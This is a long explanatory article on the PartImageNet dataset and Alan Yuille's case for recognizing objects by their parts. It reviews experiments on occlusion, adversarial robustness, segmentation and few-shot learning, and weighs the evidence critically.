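# PartImageNet and Alan Yuille's case for recognizing objects by their parts

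## Why does Alan Yuille think machines should recognize objects by their parts?

PartImageNet is a collection of about 24,000 photographs in which annotators outlined, pixel by pixel, the parts of the main object, such as the head and tail of a dog, the wings of an airplane, or the tires of a car. The photographs come from ImageNet, a much larger database that computer vision researchers use to train and compare programs that name the object in a picture. He, Yang and colleagues (2021) published PartImageNet to revive research on part-based models, which find an object's parts in order to recognize it. Alan Yuille, the last of the ten authors, has long argued that vision needs such models.

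According to a biography from IEEE, the engineers' association, Yuille is a professor of cognitive science and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, which he joined in 2016. His work on parts goes back at least to 1992, when he and two co-authors described deformable templates, adjustable outlines that a program stretches and shifts until they fit the features of a face. Much later, in *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, a talk on his research, he said he wanted algorithms that work as well as human vision, and called this aim "ridiculously ambitious".

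A mask is the set of pixels that belong to one part or object. Researchers score a predicted mask by intersection over union, the area where it overlaps the true mask divided by the total area the two cover. If the true and predicted masks of a tire each have 100 pixels and share 80, they cover 120 pixels in total, so the score is 80/120, or 0.67. If the same model scores 0.33 on side mirrors, its mean over the two classes (mIoU) is 0.50, however few pixels the mirrors take up. Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. A compositional model represents an object as parts in a spatial arrangement, and different objects can share parts.

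### More combinations than any dataset holds

Yuille criticizes deep networks, which are layers of simple computing units. A computer adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network correctly labels most of a large set of photographs. Researchers then score the network on other photographs from the same collection. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, an essay from 2019 in the online magazine The Gradient, Yuille and his Johns Hopkins colleague Chenxi Liu acknowledge that deep networks have outperformed the alternatives on such benchmarks. But they doubt that any benchmark can represent the real world, because scenes differ in their objects, positions, viewpoint, lighting and what blocks the view, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each factor.

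In *Deep Nets*, the longer paper behind the essay, Yuille and Liu (2018) count the images that a graphics program could make of a single object. With 13 settings for things like the camera, the light and the surface texture, and 1,000 values for each setting, the program can produce 10^39 images. A person sees roughly 10^9 images a year. Occlusion increases the number of possible images further. If an object has ten parts and each can be visible or hidden, there are 1,024 patterns, not counting the different objects that could hide the parts.

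The count alone proves little, because most of those 10^39 images differ from some neighbor only by a shade of light, and a network trained on a sample of them may well get the neighbors right. The argument also depends on how networks work, which Yuille and Liu describe only roughly. They suggest that a network stores an enormous dictionary of image templates and interpolates well between them, but cannot go far beyond the patterns in its training set. If so, new combinations of familiar things are the place to look for failures.

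In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Yuille, pasted a guitar over a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, an example that Yuille and Liu later used. The network then labelled the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird. Presumably its training images had included people with instruments and birds in jungles, but never a monkey with a guitar. That explanation is a conjecture, and one doctored photograph illustrates the failure more than it measures how common it is.

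Ordinary benchmarks tend to miss such errors because the test photographs have the same biases as the training photographs. In Caltech101, an early dataset, fish were the only objects with water behind them, so a program could find fish by finding water and still score well. Yuille and Liu also cite a test with computer-generated scenes in which a detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1) for one sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 as the viewpoint changed. They make an exception for medical scans, where the pancreas always lies next to the duodenum and a dataset can cover most of what occurs. For everything else, Yuille asked for tougher tests in his 2021 talk *Robust Object Detection Under Occlusion with Compositional Generative Networks*: images whose statistics differ from those of the training set, and an "adversarial examiner" that keeps changing the images to find a model's weak points.

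*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019), which Yuille co-wrote, compared people and networks more systematically. It used 500 pictures of vehicles behind two to four unrelated objects, which in most pictures hid 60 to 80% of the vehicle. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network from 2014, fell from 94.7% on unobstructed pictures to 62.6% on these, while people scored 93.3%. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 typed answers that fitted none of the five vehicle classes or more than one. If every discarded answer counted as wrong, human accuracy would be about 73%, still ten points above the network. The people also did not know the list of classes from which the network had to choose.

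### What parts should add

A finite dataset can contain every part even if it cannot contain every combination of parts. Yuille and Liu therefore propose that models learn the parts and the rules for arranging them from limited data, which would let them handle new arrangements without new examples. Yuille expects robustness, interpretability and reuse from such models. A model could have one of these benefits without the others (it could withstand occlusion, for example, without anyone being able to tell how), and the evidence for each is different.

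Recognizing objects by their parts is robust because the evidence for each part is kept separate. In his 2019 talk *Deep Compositional Networks*, Yuille said that an explicit representation of subparts lets an algorithm "switch them on and off automatically". If a wheel is hidden, it adds nothing to the score for "car", but the visible parts still count. A standard network combines features from the whole image into one decision, so the fur of a cat in front of the car can change the result. Zhu and colleagues built a model that finds subparts, then parts, then objects in this way. It reached 67.0% on their occluded vehicles, modestly better than VGG-16 but well below human performance.

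Yuille and Mottaghi (2015), in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing*, analyzed a rule that could in principle let such a model tolerate missing evidence. The rule counts a part as found when at least two of its three subparts are detected. If each subpart is detected with probability ρ, the part is found with probability ρ³ + 3ρ²(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.6 this is 0.648, and it rises to about 0.80 three levels up, with parts built from parts. Below ρ = 0.5 the probability shrinks at every level. The formula assumes that subparts are missed independently, which is often untrue of real occlusion because an object such as a bush in front of a horse hides neighboring parts together.

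If a model is interpretable, an engineer can look up which parts it found and where. Yuille and Liu expect this to make errors easier to diagnose and models harder to fool. They also suspect that debugging and safety guarantees will require interpretable models, though they acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about how much an uninterpretable model explains.

Of the benefits of using parts, reuse is the one supported by mathematics. Yuille and Mottaghi begin with the letters T and L, which consist of the same two bars in different positions. Similarly, a single leg detector works for cows, horses and yaks. If each object has three slots and any of ten parts can fill each slot, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible objects. A system that models every object separately has to search for 3,000 parts, while a system that shares parts searches for ten and then checks which arrangements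 fit.

Yuille and Mottaghi's general result concerns a hierarchy, from small parts to larger parts to whole objects. Larger parts need fewer candidate positions in the image, because the system can record their location more coarsely. If the number of part types grows ninefold from one level to the next while the number of positions falls to a ninth, the work per level stays constant. Four levels can then cover 9^4 = 6,561 objects with four units of work. Without shared parts, the work grows with the number of objects. The saving depends on the number of part types growing at each level. If it shrinks instead, as Yuille and Mottaghi think plausible for textures such as fur, sharing saves no work on an ordinary serial computer. The result covers only the amount of computation, not whether a machine can learn the right parts from photographs.

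### The Compositional Convolutional Neural Network

Compositional models long lagged behind deep networks on real photographs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. One reason was that nobody knew how to specify the building blocks of an image, the counterpart of words in a sentence. Yuille's group took the blocks from a deep network. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and replaced its final classifier with a generative model, which gives how likely each class of object is to produce the features in the image.

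1. VGG-16 turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that describe the patch of image around each grid position. Normally its last layers combine the whole grid into one score per class. The new model does without those layers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the feature vectors from all the training images. Each cluster center is a recurring pattern, and the patches near one center tend to look alike. Many of them might show a tire.
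3. For each class and each grid position, the model learns how probable each cluster is. For a car from the side, tire-like features are probable at the lower left and lower right. Every class has four such maps, which correspond roughly to four viewpoints.
4. A separate occluder model records how often the same clusters occur in random photographs that contain none of the target objects. It has no spatial layout, since an obstacle can be anywhere.
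5. At each position p the program computes how well the object map accounts for the feature (E_p) and how well the occluder model does (O_p), and keeps the larger value. The score of a map is the sum of max(E_p, O_p) over all positions. Each class takes the score of its best map, and the class with the highest score wins.

A fence in front of a car door therefore removes the door as evidence for the class "car", but it cannot lower the score at that position below the occluder model's score. The positions where O_p is larger also form a map of the obstacle, which provides the interpretability that Yuille wants. Training requires only the name of the object in each image, with no labels for parts or obstacles.

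Kortylewski and colleagues tested the model on vehicles from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with real occlusion. They trained both the model and VGG-16 first on unobstructed vehicles only, then again with artificial obstacles pasted into the training images. The table gives accuracy in percent for the strongest version of their model, which combines features from two layers.

| Share of object hidden | Test photographs | VGG-16 | Compositional network | VGG-16, obstacles in training | Compositional network, obstacles in training |
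|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,036 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 20–40% | 768 | 88.7 | 95.3 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| 40–60% | 306 | 78.8 | 90.9 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| 60–80% | 73 | 63.0 | 86.3 | 80.8 | 90.4 |

The advantage grows with the occlusion, as expected from Yuille's argument, with no loss of accuracy on unobstructed vehicles. But the bottom row rests on 73 photographs, so the gap of 23 points amounts to 17 pictures. Pasting obstacles into the training images cut that gap to about 10 points, which suggests that more varied data can provide much of the benefit Yuille attributes to structure. The rival model was also six years old at the time, and the results are relevant to the history of the idea, not to current systems.

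The method is also well suited to vehicles. In his 2021 talk, Yuille reported that performance degraded when the group went up to 100 object classes. He attributed this to using four maps per class, which he called a good approximation for vehicles but a "terrible one" for animals and boats.

### What the robustness cost

An obstacle designed by an attacker is a stricter test of the occluder model. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) used patch attacks, in which a program searches for the texture and position of a small, visible patch that will make a model fail. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors. On vehicles, one textured patch succeeded against VGG-16 in 91.6% of cases. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images, reduced this to 34.2%. The same attack succeeded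 against the compositional network in 7.8% of cases, without adversarial training. Eight patches with the same total area raised that to 49.2%, about half the rate for either version of VGG-16 under the same attack.

The compositional network did less well on German traffic signs. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, and the clusters were too coarse to distinguish them. Yuille attributed the weakness to the model's reliance on high-level features, which leave out fine detail, and said engineering tricks could fix it in the short term.

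Cosgrove and colleagues tried two ways to raise clean accuracy. They first retrained the features to be more specific to each class, which raised it to 75.9%. Then they ran a standard network first and used the compositional one only when the standard network's confidence fell below 0.95. Clean accuracy rose to 93.0%, but the textured patch's success rate also rose, from 23.7% to 64.4%, because the compositional network is never used when a patch makes the standard network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

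Accuracy under attack, calculated from clean accuracy and attack success, is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly when attacked. It fell from about 47% for the original compositional network to 33% for the combination, compared with 19% for adversarially trained VGG-16. A setting that used the compositional network more often did better than both the original and the combination, with 85.1% clean accuracy and about 54% under attack, but it lost that advantage under a second kind of attack. The compositional network therefore kept a lead on signs, but the lead was much smaller once its accuracy on unattacked signs was close to that of VGG-16.

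### Parts that nobody had labelled

The parts in these networks come from clustering, so they may not correspond to real parts of objects. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015), Wang, Zhang and colleagues called the clusters "visual concepts" and judged by eye that about seventy percent of them were coherent. To test the clusters against labelled parts, they had people draw boxes around parts such as wheels and headlights in roughly 10,000 images of six kinds of vehicle. For most of the labelled parts, at least one cluster detected the part fairly well. On a related task, finding marked points on cars, the best clusters reached a mean average precision of 0.45, compared with 0.58 for a classifier trained on labels.

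The remaining clusters fit the argument less well. Some responded to two, three or four different parts that look alike. Others responded to the background, such as sky for airplanes and railway tracks for trains. A model that counts sky as evidence for an airplane is relying on context, which is what Yuille and Liu criticize ordinary networks for doing.

Researchers could discover this only because someone had labelled the vehicles. They had little to compare the clusters with for most other objects, especially animals, which bend and turn. The one general dataset with outlined parts, PASCAL-Part, covered 20 classes. Yuille and his colleagues give this shortage as a reason for making PartImageNet, because without labels it was hard to evaluate whether models that learn parts unsupervised "have actually captured meaningful object parts".

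## What is in PartImageNet, and what did its authors find with it?

PartImageNet supplies part labels for 24,095 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, about 150 photographs per class. Annotators drew 111,960 part masks, or between four and five per photograph. The classes belong to 11 super-categories, whose members share the same part names. He and colleagues give this breakdown in the dataset's online repository:

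| Super-category | Classes | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | 46 | head, body, foot, tail |
| Reptile | 20 | head, body, foot, tail |
| Car | 19 | body, tire, side mirror |
| Biped | 17 | head, body, hand, foot, tail |
| Snake | 15 | head, body |
| Bird | 14 | head, body, wing, foot, tail |
| Fish | 10 | head, body, fin, tail |
| Bicycle | 6 | head, body, seat, tire |
| Bottle | 5 | body, mouth |
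| Boat | 4 | body, sail |
| Airplane | 2 | head, body, wing, engine, tail |

The paper lists 23 classes of car instead of 19, so its counts add up to 162 rather than the stated 158. This error probably also explains why the paper gives 118 non-rigid classes (things that bend, such as animals), while the repository has 122 animal classes. Subtracting the paper's 40 vehicle and bottle classes from 158 gives 118.

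Animals are convenient for labelling parts because a few part names fit most of them, whereas it is much less obvious how to divide up a hammer. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which later labelled parts for all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet collection, says that PartImageNet evaded this problem by concentrating on animals. But that choice makes the dataset a useful complement to the earlier work of Yuille's group, whose compositional network did best on vehicles.

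### Drawing the outlines

The team discarded ImageNet photographs of these classes if occlusion or the viewpoint left no usable parts, or if there were several target objects. Annotators outlined the parts in the remaining photographs, and inspectors and examiners checked their work.

Some part boundaries are easy to see, such as where a tire's rubber meets the metal. But there is no visible edge between a dog's head and its body, so an annotator has to decide where the neck belongs. PartImageNet gave all the images of a class to the same annotator, a rule that Li and colleagues adopted for their own dataset. This keeps the decision fairly stable within a class but does less for consistency between classes, since the annotator for one breed of dog may draw the line higher than the annotator for another.

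Such differences affect the scores. Suppose a dog's head covers 800 pixels and its neck 200. If one person counts the neck as part of the head and another does not, their head masks share 800 of the 1,000 pixels they cover together, so the intersection over union is 0.80 even though neither made a mistake. A model that has learned one convention loses the same amount of score when the test image is labeled by the other.

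### Larger in classes, smaller in masks

Ju He and colleagues describe PartImageNet as "an order of magnitude" larger than existing part datasets, excluding those devoted to people. Its closest predecessor was PASCAL-Part. In *pascal parts* (2014), Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, including Yuille, created that dataset by adding part masks to an existing collection of everyday photographs. Its public download has labels for 10,103 images. PartImageNet has about 2.4 times as many images and 8 times as many classes.

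Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues at Meta later made a third dataset, PACO, which covers common objects in photographs and video frames. Their paper, *PACO*, compares all three datasets. Its count for PASCAL-Part is higher because it includes the test images, whose labels are not in the public download.

| | PASCAL-Part | PartImageNet | PACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 20 | 158 | 75 |
| Images with part masks | 19,000 | 24,000 | 76,700 |
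| Objects with part masks | 40,000 | 24,000 | 260,300 |
| Part masks | 363,500 | 112,000 | 641,400 |
| Different part names | 127 | 13 | 200 |

The claim of an order of magnitude therefore holds, at most, for the number of classes. Four of PASCAL-Part's 20 classes, including chairs and sofas, have silhouettes but no parts, and one class is people. PartImageNet has about ten times as many classes as the remaining 15. But PASCAL-Part has more than three times as many part masks, because it contains more objects and divides them more finely. It splits a dog into 18 parts, including the muzzle, the neck, each ear and each paw, while PartImageNet splits a dog into four. Researchers can merge fine parts into coarser ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest for eyes, ears and nose, but they can't recover an ear from a mask of the whole head.

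PACO has overtaken PartImageNet in everything except the number of classes. PACO also measured the quality of its masks by having experts outline 10 to 50 examples of each object class. For 90% of the classes, the ordinary annotators' masks eventually reached a mean intersection over union of at least 0.75 with the experts' masks. PACO covers different objects and parts from PartImageNet, but this result suggests that even careful people would score well below 100% on a part segmentation test.

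Ramanathan and colleagues also argue that a dog's leg and a chair's leg look so different that the parts of different objects are "virtually independent classes", and they score a model separately on each combination of object and part. PartImageNet fits Yuille's case for reusing parts better, because it applies one set of part names to 46 classes of quadruped. The two positions are compatible if a leg detector works for both cows and horses but not for furniture. In that case, the savings from sharing parts would be limited to families of similar objects.

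### Finding parts and whole objects

PartImageNet has two ways of dividing its photographs. In the first, the training and test sets contain different images of the same 158 classes. The authors used it to test segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a part or object. The second divides the classes themselves, with 109 for training, 19 for adjusting the model and 30 for testing. The authors used it to test few-shot learning, in which a model has to recognize an unfamiliar class from a handful of examples.

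For segmentation, they trained three general-purpose models on the part masks and, separately, on whole-object masks made by merging the parts. Semantic FPN and DeepLabv3+ are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighborhoods of pixels. SegFormer is a transformer, a newer design that can relate distant regions of the image directly. The scores are test mIoU in percent.

| Model | Parts | Whole objects |
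|---|---|---|
| Semantic FPN | 58.69 | 60.50 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 64.83 | 71.79 |
| SegFormer | 65.17 | 78.56 |

Another version of the paper has somewhat lower scores for parts, between 54.6 and 61.5. The models drew inaccurate boundaries between parts, confused parts that look alike and missed small ones. Some of the boundary errors may be due as much to the annotators' conventions as to the models' weaknesses.

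SegFormer beat DeepLabv3+ by almost seven points on whole objects but by only 0.3 on parts. The authors conclude that progress in segmenting objects does not carry over to parts, and that parts need specially designed models. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only three models, and the two scores measure different things. The object score covers all 158 classes, so a model that outlines a terrier perfectly but gets the breed wrong receives no credit for those pixels. SegFormer's advantage on objects could come largely from classifying them better.

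The more important experiment for Yuille's argument tested whether learning parts helps a model find the whole object. DeepLabv3+ processes an image in successive stages, and training normally corrects it only for errors in its final output. The experiment added a second prediction at an intermediate stage and trained that on part masks, a technique called deep supervision. Adding it at the second stage made no real difference to the test score (71.75, against 71.79 without it), probably because features that early describe only small patches. The score rose to 72.26 with the prediction at the third stage and to 72.84 with it at the fourth.

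To check whether any extra training signal would help, the authors also tried whole-object masks at the fourth stage, and the score fell to 71.02. The pattern was the same in the other version of the paper, where the model scored 63.99 without deep supervision, 65.59 with part masks and 62.17 with object masks. Since the part masks add up to the object mask, the useful information must be in how they divide the object.

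However, the gain depended on the loss function, the formula that turns a model's errors into corrections. With ordinary cross-entropy, which penalizes the network for mistaking a foot for a tail, part masks gave 71.61, slightly worse than no deep supervision at all. They helped only with a version of binary cross-entropy that scores just the part a pixel belongs to and does not penalize confusion with other parts. The authors think that naming parts is harder than segmenting objects, and that the middle of the network is too early to require it, so it is better at that point to encourage pixels of the same part to have similar features.

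If this is right, the model benefited from grouping pixels and did not need to identify any group as a foot. Yuille has a stronger role for parts in mind, in which a model identifies them and then checks their arrangement. The comparison with object masks is also uncertain, because the results table names the loss for both part runs but not for the object run. If the object run used ordinary cross-entropy, it should be compared with the part run that scored 71.61, and both scored below the model without deep supervision. The authors report one score for each setting and don't indicate how much it would vary if they retrained the model, so a gain of about one point calls for some caution.

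### New classes from one photograph

Reusing parts should help with few-shot learning, because a model that has learned to recognize heads, feet and tails from 109 classes should need few examples of another quadruped. PartImageNet's hardest test gave a model one labelled photograph of each of five classes it had not been trained on, then had it sort new photographs among the five. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. An easier version provided five photographs per class.

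Two of the methods they compared were designed to use parts or key regions. One was COMPAS, which *CORL* (He, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) developed further under a new name. Like the compositional network, it learns a dictionary of parts and maps of their positions without part labels, but different classes share the maps as well as the parts. The other, DeepEMD, matches the regions of two photographs so that the total difference between matched regions is as small as possible, and uses that total as the distance between the photographs.

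The authors then gave both methods the human-drawn masks. For COMPAS, they put a box around each labelled part, extracted its features with an already trained network and clustered those features to get a better starting dictionary. They used the positions of the boxes to get better starting maps. For DeepEMD, they replaced randomly chosen regions with the labelled parts and combinations of them. The table shows accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals, and includes two methods that make no special use of parts. All six rows use the same underlying network.

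| Method | One photograph per class | Five photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| RFS | 66.8 ± 0.9 | 81.7 ± 0.6 |
| Meta-Baseline | 68.0 ± 0.3 | 82.7 ± 0.2 |
| COMPAS | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 82.3 ± 0.2 |
| COMPAS with part masks | 68.0 ± 0.5 | 82.9 ± 0.3 |
| DeepEMD | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 82.7 ± 0.4 |
| DeepEMD with part masks | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |

Without the masks, neither part-based method had a clear lead. This is surprising because DeepEMD beat Meta-Baseline by 2.7 points on miniImageNet, a standard few-shot benchmark, with one photograph per class. On PartImageNet, where the team had chosen the classes for their parts, DeepEMD was 0.7 points behind. Its advantage on miniImageNet therefore probably didn't come from recognizing parts better.

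The masks raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points. With one photograph per class, the gains are close to the margin of error. If the two runs of each method are independent, the margin on the difference is about 0.7 points for COMPAS, which gained 0.9, and 0.9 points for DeepEMD, which gained 1.2. The gains with five photographs are smaller but clearer. The masks only brought COMPAS level with Meta-Baseline, which makes no special use of parts. DeepEMD scored higher, but apparently with parts that people had outlined for it, since the paper leaves adding a part detector to future work. A detector would make mistakes, which could erase some of the gain.

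These results only weakly support compositional reuse, but the test was also not very sensitive to it. Part names like "head" and "foot" cannot distinguish one quadruped from another. To tell two breeds of dog apart, a model needs to know how their heads differ, and the annotations give only the heads' outlines. PartImageNet also shrank the photographs to the usual 84 by 84 pixels, at which size a foot may be only a few pixels wide. On the other hand, it did not deliberately keep similar classes out of the training set, which should have made it easier for the model to reuse what it had learned. Li and colleagues later reported that adding part branches to few-shot models improved accuracy on their larger dataset.

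These findings don't bear on Yuille and Mottaghi's mathematical argument that reusing parts saves computation. The few-shot experiments measured accuracy, and neither method searches for parts in the hierarchy that the argument assumes.

### No test of occlusion

In the abstract of their December 2021 preprint, He and colleagues named robustness to occlusion as one of the benefits of representing objects by their parts. In the abstract published in 2022 at ECCV, a computer vision conference, they wrote instead that parts could improve recognition and segmentation and help with tasks such as recognizing activities. The published paper has no experiment on robustness, either to occlusion or to adversarial examples.

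By discarding images whose parts were hidden, the PartImageNet team removed many of the cases in which a part-based model should have the greatest advantage. They had a practical reason, since nobody can outline a wheel that is behind a bush, and PACO's annotators likewise rejected objects with significant occlusion. Researchers who wanted to know whether part labels help with hidden objects needed a separate test set, Occluded-PartImageNet. The segmentation tests also draw their training and test images from the same collection, which Yuille and Liu had criticized because it conceals failures on unfamiliar combinations.

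## Do models trained on part labels resist occlusion and deliberate attack?

Occluded-PartImageNet consists of PartImageNet photographs with other objects pasted over them. Ju He, Yuille and others made it for their 2023 paper on Compositor, a model that segments parts and whole objects together. For each pixel, Compositor computes an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the pixel and its surroundings. It clusters pixels with similar embeddings into candidate parts, such as a head, and then assembles those parts into objects. Its mask for a dog therefore consists of its masks for the dog's head, body, feet and tail.

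Compositor was compared with MaskFormer, a general-purpose segmentation model that does not build objects out of parts. On the original photographs, Compositor had an object mIoU of 78.98 and MaskFormer had 77.92. When pasted objects covered 20 to 40% of the target, Compositor fell to 63.79 and MaskFormer to 56.73, so Compositor's lead grew from one point to seven. Compositor also led by about 4.4 points on parts in the occluded photographs.

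Yuille's argument predicts this pattern, although Compositor still lost 15 points. It is less clear whether assembling parts caused the advantage. The Compositor paper offers that explanation only as a hypothesis, and its main table for occlusion includes a single rival with a different architecture. The tests also measured segmentation rather than recognition, and a model may name a half-hidden dog correctly even if it outlines the dog badly.

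Tests with pasted obstacles can also be misleading. Kortylewski and colleagues found that TDAPNet, a rival to their compositional network, handled artificial occlusion well but real occlusion poorly. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, criticized earlier studies for using unrealistic obstacles and comparing against outdated models. They collected 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object from videos in which real things blocked the view. Transformers recognized the occluded objects better than convolutional networks did, and only modestly worse than people. Objects seen through the many small gaps in fences or foliage were still hard to recognize, especially for convolutional networks. Ordinary transformers have no explicit parts and need no part labels, so models can evidently gain much of this robustness without either.

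### A classifier that sees only part masks

The evidence on deliberate attack is more detailed. In these tests the attacker may change every pixel of an image, but only within a fixed limit. A digital photograph stores each pixel's red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by up to 8. The standard defense, adversarial training, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), so a fair comparison must include both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

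Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, combined adversarial training with a model in two stages:

1. A segmenter (DeepLabv3+, built on the standard network ResNet-50) gives each pixel a score for every part and for the background.
2. The program condenses the resulting masks into a few numbers. One version averages each mask over a 4 by 4 grid. Another describes each part by five numbers: a confidence score, two coordinates for its center, and its spread in height and width.
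3. A tiny classifier names the object from these numbers alone, without access to the photograph.

Both stages learn together from one combined loss:

L = (1 − c) · L_class(x\*, y) + c · L_seg(x\*, M)

Here x\* is the altered image, y the correct class and M the human-drawn part masks. L_class penalizes a wrong class and L_seg penalizes wrongly labelled pixels. The weight c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the masks count. The attacker chooses x\* to maximize L_class in order to change the model's answer.

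The task on PartImageNet was to assign each photograph to one of 11 super-categories, such as bird or car. Sitawarin and colleagues ignored the dataset's own divisions and split the photographs at random, so the same breeds of dog appear in training and testing. They compared their models with an ordinary ResNet-50 of nearly the same size. First they used standard adversarial training, which gave all the models similar accuracy under attack. Then they used TRADES, a variant that penalizes any difference between a model's predictions on the original and the altered image. The weight of that penalty controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and they set it so that all the models had similar clean accuracy. The attack limit was 8/255 throughout.

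| Training | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| | Part model, grid | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| | Part model, five numbers per part | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| TRADES, light penalty | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 7.7 |
| | Part model, grid | 90.9 | 19.8 |
| | Part model, five numbers per part | 90.8 | 24.1 |

The better part model gained almost 12 points of clean accuracy when accuracy under attack was similar, and 16 points of accuracy under attack when clean accuracy was similar. The size of the second gain depends on the setting. With a heavier penalty, ResNet-50 and the grid model both had a clean accuracy of 83.4%, and the grid model was about seven points more accurate under attack (38.0% versus 31.2%).

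Under attack, both ResNet-50 (7.7%) and the part model (24.1%) are less accurate than a program that answers "quadruped" every time. Of PartImageNet's 158 classes, 46 are quadrupeds, so that program would be right for roughly 29% of the photographs, and no attack could change its answer. The part model resists attack much better than ResNet-50 in this comparison, but an attacker can still make it fail on about three images out of four.

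The advantage also appeared on two other datasets. On street scenes, where the models only had to tell people from vehicles, the better of the part models raised accuracy under attack from 52.5% to 63.0%, with similar accuracy on clean images. On five classes from PASCAL-Part, the grid model raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 29.9% and was three points more accurate on clean images.

### What the part labels contributed

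Using parts did not protect the models without adversarial training. With ordinary training, both part models scored about 95% on clean images and 0.0% under attack, the same as ResNet-50. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can mislead the segmenter, and the classifier then receives the wrong parts. In a separate test, the segmenter's accuracy when attacked was under 10% after ordinary training and above 60% after adversarial training.

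Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the part models without part labels by removing L_seg from the loss. Under standard adversarial training, the grid model's accuracy under attack was 39.6% without the labels and 39.4% with them, but its clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76.9% when the labels were removed. In this comparison, the small gain under attack over ResNet-50 came from the architecture, and the labels improved clean accuracy. Since the two kinds of accuracy trade off, the labels may well account for much of the gain under TRADES, but the ablation did not include TRADES.

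Labels for whole objects provided most of the same benefit. When the researchers replaced the part masks with object masks, the best grid model reached 83.5% clean accuracy and 39.2% under attack. Object masks raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and part masks by 8.7, so dividing the object into parts added about two points.

Other variants show how little the model depended on the arrangement of parts. Averaging each mask over the whole image, instead of over a 4 by 4 grid, removes all information about where a part is and leaves the classifier with only how much of the picture each part seems to occupy. With the same training settings, both versions scored 83.9% on clean images and 39.9% under attack. This makes sense because the part labels already include the super-category. Once the segmenter has found a "bird head", the classifier has almost nothing left to work out. In Yuille's account,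 by contrast, different objects share parts and are distinguished by how those parts are arranged.

In one variant, the segmenter and the classifier shared internal features, but the classifier never received the finished masks. This variant did about as well as the grid model, with 85.7% accuracy on clean images and 39.4% under attack at the setting that best resisted attacks. Giving the classifier the original photograph along with the masks made it slightly worse. The labels therefore seem to help mainly by improving the network's features, which a model can use whether or not it recognizes objects by their parts.

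A later theoretical result gives one reason why more detailed labels might do this. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied a simple network that sorts data into two classes, each made up of several distinct clusters. They proved that training on only the two class labels makes each unit in the network learn an average of the clusters in a class. For k clusters in d dimensions, an attacker can then defeat the network with a change whose size grows like √(d/k). A network that learns each cluster separately can withstand changes whose size grows like √d, and training on cluster labels is enough to produce such a network. With 100 clusters, it can withstand changes about ten times as large as those that defeat the first network, ignoring constants.

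The theorem fits the PartImageNet results only loosely. If part labels worked like cluster labels, they should have given some protection even with ordinary training, but the part models trained that way scored 0.0%. The proof also assumes that clusters are cleanly separated, while the parts of an animal appear together in the same photograph.

### When an attack succeeds

When a part model misclassifies an image, its masks show what went wrong. Sitawarin and colleagues displayed the masks for ten randomly chosen test photographs before and after an attack. When the attack succeeded, the model gave most of the object's pixels part names from the wrong class, but it still largely separated the animal from the background and the parts from one another. Across most of their models, the segmenter labelled over 80% of pixels correctly on clean images and about 70% on attacked ones.

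The researchers suspect that the stability of these shapes explains the model's robustness. If so, grouping a part's pixels is easier for the network than naming the part, much as in PartImageNet's deep supervision experiment. The masks help an engineer explain a known error, but a neat outline with the wrong name gives no warning of an attack.

### Noise, backgrounds and textures

In practice, most images that confuse a model were not made by an attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore made three more test sets from PartImageNet and ImageNet photographs. The first added noise, blur, bad weather and other corruptions. The second placed objects in front of backgrounds typical of another class. The third gave objects misleading textures while keeping their shapes. The researchers trained each model ten times using ordinary training, and the 95% confidence intervals below come from those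 runs.

| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | Part model, five numbers per part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 82.3 ± 1.6 | 85.8 ± 0.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 58.6 ± 4.2 | 65.1 ± 2.1 |
| Altered textures | 40.6 ± 1.8 | 45.7 ± 2.7 |

The gains are moderate but consistent, and the part model beat ResNet-50 on all 15 types of corruption. The background test comes closest to testing Yuille and Liu's complaint that networks rely on context, such as water behind a fish, and the part model still failed on about a third of those images. The gains may also not be due to parts, since training on object masks would also teach a network to separate an animal from its background, and the researchers did not run these tests on a model trained that way.

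### Fewer and cheaper labels

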